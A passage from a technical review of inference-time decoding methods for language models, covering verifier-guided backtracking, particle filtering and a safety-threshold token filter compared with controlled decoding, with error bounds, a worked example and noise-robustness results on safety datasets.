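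Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, had already tried a simpler form of backtracking on a similar task. When a trained classifier predicted an error, their method erased the last few tokens and replaced them with the base model's most likely choices, up to four times per response. With this method, 71.4% of the requested test cases were both correct and distinct, compared with 66.0% for ordinary sampling. A classifier that returned random numbers gave 66.3%, which suggests that the improvement came from the trained classifier's predictions rather than from rewriting alone. But the standard error for ordinary sampling was 4.2 points, so the improvement is uncertain.

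Particle filtering is a faster alternative because it develops many partial responses in parallel. After each step, it copies those whose value has risen and drops some of those whose value has fallen. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove that its error is at most

√(H² × C × (D + 1) / N),

where N is the number of partial responses, C limits how much an ideal decoder would raise any token's probability, and D measures the scorer's error. The time needed grows only with H if all N run in parallel, but the bound can demand an enormous N. For a sixty-token response, a perfect scorer and C = 2, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 takes 720,000 partial responses. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) gives a different bound in which N grows in proportion to length, if every value is within a fixed factor of the expected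 final one.

Particle filtering can work with far fewer particles in practice. Golowich and colleagues found that with N = 32, it beat best-of-32 on most of 500 mathematics problems. However, more accurate scorers didn't produce more correct answers, and less accurate ones often did better. The researchers measured accuracy by how well the scorer reproduced the ideal distribution, and they concluded that this may be the wrong measure for predicting success on such problems.

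*Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends VGB's backtracking from text to image generation and planning, and errors in intermediate values still don't change the final distribution. Its experiments show gains at larger budgets, but evaluating so many candidates can cancel the benefit when the budget is small.

### Intervening only when the value is low

Another way to limit the damage is to use the scorer less often. Botta and colleagues raised their score from 67.6% to 71.4% by lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1, so that backtracking happened only when the classifier was very confident of an error.

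Einbinder and colleagues base a decoding rule on this idea. Their scorer predicts the chance that the finished reply will be safe. The decoder rejects any token that would lower this chance below a threshold c, and leaves the relative odds of all other tokens unchanged. In practice, it samples several tokens from the base model and takes the first that passes. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest predicted chance of a safe reply.

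Suppose three tokens have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and safety values of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.30. With c = 0.5, the filter removes the third and gives the others probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375. Controlled decoding would also raise the first token's probability relative to the second's, even though both are likely to lead to a safe reply.

The threshold limits how often the filter interferes with replies that would have been safe anyway. If a reply's value falls below c, its chance of ending safely is less than c. Among replies that fall below the threshold, there are therefore at most c/(1 − c) safe ones for every unsafe one. If the base model is safe with probability p on a given prompt, the share of its safe replies that the filter disturbs is at most

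c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p.

For p = 0.9, this is 11% at c = 0.5 and under 3% at c = 0.2. The calculation requires true values. For a learned scorer, Einbinder and colleagues instead use held-out safe replies to set a threshold that keeps the expected share disturbed below a chosen limit.

A scorer error affects the filter only if it moves a token across the threshold, whereas any error can change the token odds in controlled decoding. If each value can be wrong by up to η, the total variation distance between the intended and actual token probabilities can reach tanh(λη/2). For η = 0.1, that is 0.10 at λ = 2 and 0.46 at λ = 10. The filter does better when few tokens have values near the threshold, but it can do worse when many do.

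To test this, Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the scorer's values at every token. The table shows the share of harmless replies with no added noise and with the most noise, which had twice the standard deviation of the values.

| Dataset | Filter, no added noise | Filter, most noise | Controlled decoding, no added noise | Controlled decoding, most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data | 93.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.0% |
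| PKU-SafeRLHF | 93.5% | 87.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| BeaverTails | 92.5% | 89.5% | 88.5% | 87.0% |

The filter did better than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons, across five noise levels and three datasets. But it was already ahead without added noise, and on two of the datasets noise reduced its performance more than controlled decoding's. The test therefore shows that the filter remained useful with a noisy scorer, not that noise affected it less. Controlled decoding also ran at a low strength, λ = 0.2, which limits how much noise can change its output.

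In the main comparison, the filter's replies stayed closer to the base model's than the other methods' replies did, with a similar or better balance of safety and helpfulness. The same Llama model supplied the safety labels for training and judged the results, so the evaluation could miss that model's biases. The added noise was also drawn anew at every token, whereas if a scorer consistently rated one kind of harmful reply as safe, the filter would let it through every time.
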